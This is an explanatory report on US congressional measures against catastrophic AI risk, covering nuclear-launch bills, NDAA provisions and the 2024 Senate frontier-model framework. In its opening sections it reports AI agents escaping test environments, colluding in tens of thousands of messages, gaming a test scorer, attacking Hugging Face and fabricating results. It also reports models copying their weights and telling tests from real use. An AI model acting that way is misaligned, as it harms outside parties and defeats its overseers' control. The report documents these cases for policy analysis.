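# Members of Congress and the risk of AI catastrophe or loss of control

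## What Congress means by catastrophic AI risk, and how a bill becomes law

Since 2023 a small but growing number of members of the United States Congress have proposed measures against catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, including the risk that people lose control of AI systems. An early proposal, from 2023, would keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for overseeing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later wrote a bill for federal testing of advanced AI. Another bill would ban artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains. By December 2026 Congress had enacted almost none of these proposals.

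Congress has no agreed definition of catastrophic (or extreme) AI risk. The phrase usually covers mass death, very large economic damage or harm on a comparable scale, and each bill sets its own threshold.

This report focuses on senators and representatives who have written or sponsored a measure on extreme AI risk, or have formally pressed for one. Cosponsors, who add their names to another member's bill, are a weaker case. Sponsors collect cosponsors to show "a solid base of support" for an idea, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office. A list of cosponsors is therefore good evidence that a bill has support, but weak evidence of what each cosponsor believes. A senator might sign on because of a single clause, or as a favour to a colleague, without having a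 view on whether an AI system could escape human control.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people do using an AI system as a tool. Suppose someone with no training in biology wants to spread a disease, and asks a chatbot how to grow the pathogen and what to do when the first attempts fail. The danger comes from the user, because the model is doing what it was asked to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices this sort of help. It adds that it is difficult to assess how far the practical obstacles to making a biological weapon still hold people back.

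Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or operator, and neither can reliably stop or correct it. Suppose a company that means no harm gives a job to an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision), and the agent copies itself to rented computers elsewhere and keeps working after staff shut down the original. Researchers have seen a limited version of this in the laboratory. A survey by Bengio and colleagues cites a study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The survey also found that models could not yet reliably manage other steps, such as passing the identity checks required to open a cloud computing account.

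The survey's definition is stricter than the working one above. Its loss of control scenarios are those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". For this to happen, a system must have the necessary abilities, tend to use them in harmful ways, and be deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The systems of 2025 lacked the necessary abilities. Experts disagree widely about the future. Some consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the abilities, or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time.

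That assessment rests on evidence from before December 2025, and a newer definition sets a lower bar. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, announced a brief by 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer dependably steer, restrict or halt an AI system that acts on its own, even if the situation is not irreversible or nearly so. If legislators wrote a duty that began only when recovery was close to impossible, it would begin too late to be of much use. A duty based on the panel's wording could arguably apply to events that have already happened.

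A law written for misuse would miss loss of control because a drafter worried about misuse will mostly write duties about users and release. The company must know its customers, make sure the model refuses requests about weapons, and have testers check before release whether a determined user can get round the refusals. None of these duties covers an agent that breaks into someone else's computers from the developer's own test environment, months before any customer has used it.

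Misuse and loss of control are also tested differently. To test for misuse, an evaluator asks for something dangerous and sees whether the model provides it. To test for loss of control, the evaluator has to find out what the system does when nobody has asked for anything dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model will behave well in real use.

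The UN panel's brief, excerpted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes random mistakes from misalignment, in which a system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what the user wants. Developers can often reduce random mistakes by making the system more competent, but better planning can strengthen a misaligned system's unwanted behaviour. A statute that treated AI risk as a matter of ordinary product quality and asked only for fewer errors could therefore leave misalignment unaddressed.

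Safeguards against loss of control, such as a shutdown mechanism or a limit on what an agent may access, likewise do little to stop a person from using a model to help carry out a poisoning. They do even less once a developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download, because nobody can recall them. Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control, since a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control.

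### The incidents of July and August 2026

Until the summer of 2026, members of Congress who wanted to talk about loss of control had to rely mainly on laboratory studies and forecasts. In July and August, disclosures showed that AI agents being tested at the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached outside systems.

The OpenAI case is the best documented. In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The figures available to members of Congress come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages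 and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, so that they could get passing marks on tasks, many of which were impossible. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. This fits the definition of misalignment, because no user or developer had asked for it, though it differs from the popular idea of a machine rebellion.

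METR's account has limits, most of which it discloses. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. A small part of the agents' communication is missing from the data, and the records were so long that the researchers had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its text notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. The headline figures, which METR gives as approximations, are probably of the right order of magnitude. METR could not explain why so many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, a gap that bears directly on the question of control.

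Less is known about the other cases. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, write that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. They involved three organisations and misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Agents under test at Meta also reached outside systems. METR has recorded 44 incidents in which large developers' agents did something their users did not want, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

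The attack was not a loss of control by the stricter definition, because it ended and nothing suggests that OpenAI permanently lost command of its systems. Loss of control is harder to rule out under the definition used by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, since for several days hundreds of agents did things that their operator had not reliably constrained. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and also chaired the February survey, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel declined to predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. It said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. A sceptic in Congress could therefore read the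 summer's incidents as a run of security failures that call for better security. Other members demanded urgent action, and several of the later bills cite the incidents.

### Compute thresholds

A bill on frontier models has to specify which models it covers. Dangerous capabilities are hard to define and harder to measure in advance, so drafters often use a compute threshold, which is based on the number of calculations used to train a model or the cost of that computing. Two thresholds come up repeatedly. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶.

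On paper the two look nearly alike, but one is ten times the other. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (a round figure, about right for a leading AI chip of 2023). Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Then:

- 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 25 million seconds, or about 289 days.

The developer would need 100,000 chips to finish the larger run in the same 29 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the smaller run costs about $14 million and the larger about $139 million. A bill with a $100 million threshold would cover only the larger run. If the price of computing halved, the bill would cover neither run, while a threshold based on the number of operations would still cover the same runs as before.

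Such a rule lets developers know before training begins whether the law applies, and lets small companies and university laboratories see that it does not apply to them. But computing power is only loosely related to danger, and the relationship may be weakening. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains came increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer. A threshold that counts only initial training would miss both.

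### From bill to law

A framework, like the one the four senators published in 2024, can't become law until a member of Congress introduces it as a bill. In the House, the Speaker then refers the bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it and names one of them as primary. The Senate almost always refers a bill to a single committee, the one responsible for its main subject. Because AI touches commerce, defence, energy and criminal law, the way a sponsor drafts an AI bill can affect which committees receive it.

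Most bills never get out of committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, and the chair decides which ones get attention, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The chair always belongs to the majority party. A committee may hold a hearing, at which witnesses discuss the proposal, but a hearing alone does not advance the bill. For that, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to report it to the full chamber. Committees seldom hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote. A reported bill joins a calendar of measures that the chamber may take up, but many of those never reach the floor.

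In the House, a determined majority can pass a bill fairly quickly. The Senate has no rule that lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so opponents can block one by threatening to prolong debate indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster. Senators can overcome it through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths agree (usually 60 senators), further consideration is limited to 30 hours, and the final vote then needs only a simple majority. Opponents can also force a cloture vote earlier, on whether to take up the bill at all. Neither party has 60 seats in the current Senate, so a contested AI bill needs votes from both parties. It also needs several days of floor time, which the majority leader may want for other business.

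The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent. A senator asks that the Senate pass a bill, and if nobody objects, it passes without a recorded vote. One objection is enough to block the request. Senators often signal an objection privately beforehand, which is known as placing a hold. Making a request takes little effort, and it can be worthwhile even when it is sure to fail, because it forces an opponent to object in public.

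Sponsors can also attach a proposal to a bill that Congress is going to pass anyway. The favourite choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Senate amendments do not ordinarily have to concern the bill's subject until the Senate has voted for cloture, so sponsors benefit from offering their text early. The House has a stricter rule on subject matter, though it can waive it. Both chambers must approve identical text, and negotiators can drop a provision from either chamber's version while they reconcile the two. The bill then goes to the president, whose veto Congress can override only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Overrides are rare, so sponsors have to consider the president's position long before the bill gets that far.

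A bill must complete all of these steps within one two-year Congress. The current Congress, the 119th, ends in early January 2027, and every bill still pending then lapses, however far it has advanced. The lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and that date, is the last chance to pass bills introduced in 2025 and 2026. After that, a sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the bill under a new number, collect cosponsors again and wait for a new committee referral. Because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, different committee chairs will decide whether to take it up.

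## The 2023 bill against AI control of nuclear launch, and what defence laws adopted

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and three House members announced a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. The House members were Democrats Ted Lieu of California (who later wrote the AI Kill Switch Act) and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Republican Ken Buck of Colorado. The bill never came to a vote. Congress enacted a weaker provision in 2024, and in June 2026 a Senate committee approved a prohibition much closer to the original bill.

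### What the bill would have done

The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) is five pages long, and most of it consists of nine findings, the statements of fact used to justify a bill. The first four deal with autonomous weapons and the law of war, and include an argument by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic that robots lack the compassion and judgment to treat people humanely. The next three record existing positions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and that it seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The State Department issued a similar declaration in February 2023. The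 last two findings concern the effects of nuclear war and the need for human judgment in nuclear command.

None of the nine mentions a malfunction or a system that acts against its operators' intent. The drafters were worried about a government deliberately handing the launch decision to a machine.

After its findings, the bill gives a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Its one binding sentence bars the government from spending federal funds, in any fiscal year, to use an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. Congress controls federal spending, so it often forbids an activity by refusing to fund it, and a ban that covers every fiscal year needs no renewal.

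The bill bans the use of an autonomous launch system but not its design or construction, although the Pentagon would have had little reason to pay for a system it could never lawfully switch on. The bill contains no penalty of its own and no requirement to report to Congress.

### One officer and two AI systems

The bill defines meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and of the time, location and manner of use. This definition lists what a human must control, but leaves both "control" and "meaningful" undefined. It sets no minimum for how much the person must know or how long they must have to think, and it does not require that they be able to check the information the machine gives them.

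The bill uses the definition of "autonomous weapons system" in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, as of the day of enactment. The Pentagon therefore could not have avoided the ban by later rewriting the directive. The definition is narrow, covering only systems that can both select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

Suppose that satellites and radars pick up what may be incoming missiles. One AI system sorts the sensor data and reports an attack with high confidence. Another proposes a strike in response, complete with targets and a launch time. An officer with a few minutes to decide looks at the screen and approves. (In reality only the president can authorise a nuclear strike, but a president reading the same screen would have the same problem.)

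The ban probably wouldn't apply. The software could recommend a strike but not carry one out, so it was not an autonomous weapons system under the directive, and the question of meaningful human control does not arise.

If the Pentagon had connected the software to the launchers, so that it could fire by itself but ran in a mode that waited for approval, the system would meet the definition. The officer's approval would then have to amount to control. On a literal reading it does, since nothing happens unless the officer agrees. On a stricter reading, the officer could be said not to control the selection of targets, because the machine chose them and the officer only accepted them. The text doesn't settle which reading is right. On either reading, it makes no difference that the officer believed an attack was happening solely because of AI-processed data.

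Pentagon policy at the time did address that last gap, at least in words. The Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, and early warning is surely part of informing them. The bill would have put only part of this policy into law, although the sponsors' press release, reprinted by the local news site Framingham Source, described it as codifying the existing policy.

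The rules for conventional warfare have a similar gap. Directive 3000.09 focuses on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon relied on a lot of AI decision-support software to plan strikes in its 2026 war with Iran, as a Hudson Institute analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The bill would also have done little about loss of control. A spending ban restrains officials deciding how to use a system. If an AI system got into a command network against everyone's intent, no official would have spent money to use it that way, so the ban would not apply.

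### Was a statute redundant?

One could object that the bill forbade something nobody in the government proposed to do, since the United States already had a policy of human control, as the bill's sponsors said.

In their press release, the sponsors presented the bill as a guard against "any future change in policy". Lieu wanted a human to keep control of nuclear weapons "no matter what happens in the future". A posture review is an executive branch document that the next administration can replace without asking Congress, whereas repealing a statute takes another act of Congress.

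Later events show how easily an administration can revise the limits it has set on its own use of AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected it to change more often than in the past, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) published by the Institute for Law & AI. Michael's examples were mine-hunting drones and missile interceptors, so none of this is evidence that anyone wants to automate nuclear launch.

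The sponsors also relied on the commission's recommendation, which paired an American affirmation with similar promises from Russia and China. This is a weaker reason for a statute, because a president can make such a promise without one. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) reports that President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed on human control over nuclear use at a meeting in Lima in November 2024. Congress had not yet enacted anything on the subject. A law might still make the American promise more credible.

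In the House, 21 Democrats, including Lieu, and five Republicans sponsored the bill, according to LegiScan (2023). In the Senate, Markey had three cosponsors (Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders), none of them Republican. The House bill went to the committees on Armed Services and Foreign Affairs, and Markey's went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Senate referral is the last major action listed on ProPublica's page for Markey's bill (2023). Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

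### What Congress enacted in 2024

By then Congress had put a provision on AI and nuclear weapons, section 1638, into the NDAA for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. Encode, an advocacy group that works on AI, had lobbied the offices of both armed services committees for it. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* names Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, as the provision's champions in Congress. The section's wording, available in AGORA (a database of AI laws and policies) as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, differs from the 2023 bill's in almost every respect.

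| | 2023 bill (not enacted) | Section 1638 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Ban on spending federal funds | Sense of Congress and statement of policy |
| Central words | No funds "may be obligated or expended" | AI efforts "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" |
| Human role | Control of targets, time, location and manner of use | "Positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions |
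| Wider nuclear command systems | Outside the ban | Includes weapons' functionality and the validation of orders |
| Definitions | Autonomous weapons system; meaningful human control | None |

Section 1638 only states US policy. An official who built an automated launch system would be acting against that policy but would not be breaking a ban. Encode's announcement that the measure keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control" therefore overstates its effect. Encode helped to develop the text, so it is not a neutral judge of it. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes the section as a direction that nuclear weapons must remain under "meaningful human control", but that phrase comes from the 2023 bill and does not appear in section 1638.

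The section does have some value, because a president cannot withdraw it alone, as he could a posture review, and a committee that suspects the Pentagon of drifting from it can quote it at a hearing. Although it is less strict than the 2023 bill, on paper it comes closer to addressing loss of control. A system that forged or wrongly validated a launch order would compromise "the validation of communications from command authorities", whether or not anyone meant it to, and the 2023 bill did not cover that case.

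Section 1638 does not help the officer in the example. Its opening supports AI tools that could strengthen the security of early warning networks, and calls only for "particular care" in adopting them. The section requires human involvement in carrying out the president's decision, and the officer's approval would satisfy that requirement.

Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2024), in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*, found the rest of the law similar. They called its AI provisions the first and probably the only ones that Congress would pass in 2023 and 2024, and judged that these did not substantially regulate the use of AI. Congress can put strict prohibitions in a defence bill when enough members want them, so the use of a defence bill doesn't explain why these provisions did so little to regulate AI. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the NDAA for fiscal 2019 effectively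 banned the government from using certain telecommunications companies, including Huawei, and that the one for fiscal 2026 bans certain foreign AI products such as DeepSeek.

### The Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI

The next year's defence bill, the NDAA for fiscal 2026, became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 orders the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to consider AI systems that do not exist yet.

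The idea appeared earlier in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced on 31 July 2025. Rounds proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", and his bill defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Section 1535 keeps almost the same members and the same dates, but it drops AGI from the committee's name and doesn't define the term, even though several of the committee's tasks depend on it.

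The tasks themselves changed more. Rounds asked for a strategy for adopting AGI, with "ethical and policy guardrails", measurable goals and new ways of paying for it, such as loan guarantees. The enacted list, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces, begins with a policy for evaluating and governing AI systems more advanced than any existing ones, and for reducing their risks. The committee must also:

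- forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, including AI agents and new chip designs;
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop defences against their use of it;
- study how advanced AI on Pentagon networks would affect commanders, including whether humans could override it through technical or other controls.

The question about override concerns loss of control, and Rounds's bill did not include it. But section 1535 only requires the committee to study the question. It does not require the systems the Pentagon buys to allow an override.

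The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, and most of the other named members are the second-ranking officers of the armed services and under secretaries. They had to be in place by 1 April 2026 and must meet at least every three months. Their report is due on 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public, and the committee expires at the end of 2027.

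It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline. Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed or had met, but they say this is not necessarily a concern, because the law doesn't require the department to announce either step. They are more worried that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget, and that it may meet only three or four times before its report is due, depending on when it first convened. Its busy members may also delegate the work to subordinates with less authority, who could write something that satisfies Congress but puts off the hard disagreements. The case for the committee is that senior officials would otherwise have little reason to spend time on AGI.

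At least one senator, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, has pressed for more. In a letter of 3 March 2026, published in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days. He wanted the committee to examine whether AI systems could become so good at AI research that their abilities grow very rapidly, a process also called recursive self-improvement. He was concerned that this might give China or the United States a lasting lead, but he did not ask whether either country could control the result. He also asked how Chinese officials think about the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and how the Pentagon would detect a secret AI project.

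Section 1533 of the same law may matter sooner, because it deals with models that the Pentagon already uses. It requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027, and the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year within the department, and that systems still in research or testing are excluded. A warning tool used by only a few dozen nuclear planners would not qualify, however much depended on it.

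### The prohibition returns in the fiscal 2027 bill

Congress spent three years asking for information about autonomous weapons in general before either armed services committee tried to write detailed rules. The NDAA for fiscal 2024 required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act added a requirement for written notice within 30 days each time the Pentagon waives the directive.

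The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in June 2026. Its draft NDAA for fiscal 2027 largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island. Reed was also one of the four senators behind the 2024 framework. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the draft. They may have done so partly because the bill supports military use of AI. It would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, under continuous human oversight. A dispute earlier in the year between the Pentagon and Anthropic, in which Directive 3000.09 featured prominently, had also drawn attention to the subject.

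The draft would prohibit the use of AI and autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. This is stronger than section 1638. Because it names AI in general, it also does not depend on the definition of an autonomous weapons system, unlike the 2023 bill. However, it is weaker than that bill in another respect, because the bill also covered target selection. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had introduced a separate bill on 2 June to ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out.

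Whether the draft would allow an officer to approve an AI's recommendation to strike depends on its wording. If the law bars using AI *for* a launch decision, it arguably bars using AI to recommend the strike. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) summarises the measure as essentially a ban on using AI *to launch* nuclear weapons, and under that wording the officer's approval would probably be enough to comply. Negotiators who want the law to cover AI-generated advice, or to exempt it, should say so in the text.

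The rules for other weapons are more detailed. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene in or terminate its operation, and fall back on manual control. The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These are practical safeguards against loss of control, but they would apply only to the military's own systems. A defence bill like this largely does not affect private AI developers, except as suppliers to the military.

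The House committee's version would require less. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify the human commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The full House passed its bill, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

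The bill stalled in the Senate over other matters. A cloture vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July. Democrats voted against it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the overall level of funding. This also held up a nuclear prohibition that two senior Democrats had written. By 17 November negotiators still had no agreement on total defence spending, the hardest of the open questions according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, told reporters he expected the NDAA and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*).

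If the lame-duck session ends without an NDAA, the prohibition lapses with the rest of the bill. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee and would ordinarily become its chair in January. He would then be well placed to put the prohibition into the next NDAA.

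## The Romney, Reed, Moran and King framework of 2024

The defence laws apply mostly to the Pentagon, but private companies build nearly all frontier models. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) and Angus King (independent, Maine) proposed rules for those companies. They wanted a federal body to license each frontier model before its release. In December they and a fifth senator introduced a bill that dropped the licence but let the government block a release, with prison terms for violations. Both versions dealt with misuse and barely addressed loss of control.

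### Why only four threats

The senators made their case in a letter of 16 April 2024 to Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, who led the Senate's working group on AI. The Office of Senator Angus King published the full letter in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). The senators acknowledged that experts also worried about disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, and asked the working group to consider those problems too. But they confined their own framework to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and offered it "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on other risks.

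The senators chose these four threats partly because the government's own security agencies had already warned about them. The letter cites the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence community, the National Counterterrorism Center and officials at the Energy Department, among others. These sources probably carry weight with both parties, unlike most sources on bias or disinformation. The senators also saw a gap in the law. Witnesses at a September 2023 Senate hearing had testified that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models. And a short list of threats would limit the burden on an industry that the senators wanted to stay ahead of foreign rivals.

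The senators' evidence was mostly about what future models might do. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory had told another Senate committee that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The letter also describes a study in which testers got a language model to produce instructions for a dirty bomb, though the study's author said that the initial results contained information widely available online. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could also already find much of the information on biological weapons, and that the danger would become clearer once a single tool gathered it for people with no expertise. A fair test therefore has to measure how much a model adds to what people can already do, which is the approach the December bill took.

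Nearly every danger in the letter comes from people who intend harm. Romney spoke of risks to "our humanity at large" when he announced the framework, but described its purpose as stopping adversaries and "bad actors" from misusing AI.

### One model, from the purchase of chips to release

The two-page framework would cover models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development, according to the text in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). The threshold came from President Biden's executive order, and the senators wanted the government to re-evaluate it regularly. A specialised biology model trained with fewer operations would be exempt, however dangerous it was.

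Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations and orders 100,000 chips to train it. At the chip speed and price assumed in the earlier compute-threshold example, training would take about 87 days and cost about $417 million.

Whoever sells or rents out the chips would act first, reporting the large order to the oversight body and checking who the customer is, with particular care if the customer is foreign. The government would therefore learn about the project from someone other than the developer, probably months before the model existed.

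Before training a model, the company would have to notify the oversight body but would not need permission. While developing the model, it would have to build in safeguards against the four threats and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent leaks or theft of the model. The senators left open whether it would also have to report on these measures.

The company would need a licence only to release the model. The evaluation before licensing could consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four threats. If evaluators found, for example, that the model usually refused to help users grow a pathogen but that persistent users could get around the refusals, the oversight body could license it for vetted customers or for limited public use. The body could allow open-source release of a model it judged low-risk.

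The licence applies to the release of a model, so a hospital or bank that builds a product on a licensed model would not need its own licence. The Press Herald's *Sen. Angus King joins bipartisan push to develop oversight* (2024) was therefore slightly inaccurate when it described a system for approving high-risk "uses" of AI. The framework sets no deadline for the evaluation and no penalty for releasing a model without a licence, which is understandable because the senators published it to gather comments.

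Suppose the model, working as an agent in the company's own tests, breaks out of the test environment and attacks another firm's computers. The company has not yet applied for a licence, and nothing in the framework requires it to test for this behaviour. The cybersecurity standards might help, but their stated purpose is to prevent leaks and theft. The oversight body would have to study new risks and report them to Congress, which could lead to better rules later. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during testing, the stage at which this framework would have required the least.

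### Four candidates for the oversight body

The senators did not say who should issue the licences. They listed four options and gave a short case for each:

- **An interagency body** would draw on specialists from several departments and keep those departments coordinated. Its model would be the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks.
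- **The Commerce Department** could use two of its existing agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.
- **The Energy Department** knows high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information and restricted data.
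- **A new agency** could be the best fit if the risks of frontier models don't fall neatly under any existing agency.

Whichever option Congress chose, the body would need AI engineers and specialists in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber security. Other agencies could lend the specialists.

In PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, Nicholas Reese, a professor at New York University, criticised two of the framework's options. He said Commerce and NIST are not set up as oversight agencies, so Congress would have to change their powers by statute. He called a new agency "an extreme step" that would add a layer of approval for the military and the intelligence agencies, which need to move faster. He preferred the office in the Department of Homeland Security that works on weapons of mass destruction.

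His point about Commerce is correct but not a strong objection, since a licensing system would need a statute whichever agency Congress chose to run it. His worry about the military is harder to assess, because the framework doesn't specify whether a model built for the Pentagon would need a licence. The Homeland Security office would suit a law about weapons but would be an odd place to put any later duty to test whether a model stays under control.

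The choice also affects what the government can test. Some questions about nuclear or biological weapons require classified knowledge, which favours Energy. Commerce deals with technology companies more routinely, and it already helps determine who can buy advanced chips through export controls. The December bill gave the role to Commerce, though Senators Hawley and Blumenthal later chose Energy for their evaluation programme.

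### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's critique

The senators asked for comments by 17 May 2024, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. On that day the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent Romney's office a five-page response. MIRI, a Berkeley research nonprofit founded in 2000, believes there is a significant chance that AI smarter than humans will threaten humanity's existence.

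MIRI's *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), which lists Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett as contacts, called the framework "an excellent first step" and praised the senators' emphasis on international coordination. Its main criticism was that the framework covered only misuse. It argued that as general-purpose systems come to match and then far exceed people at most cognitive tasks, even well-meaning users could cause a catastrophe, because nobody could reliably control how the systems behave.

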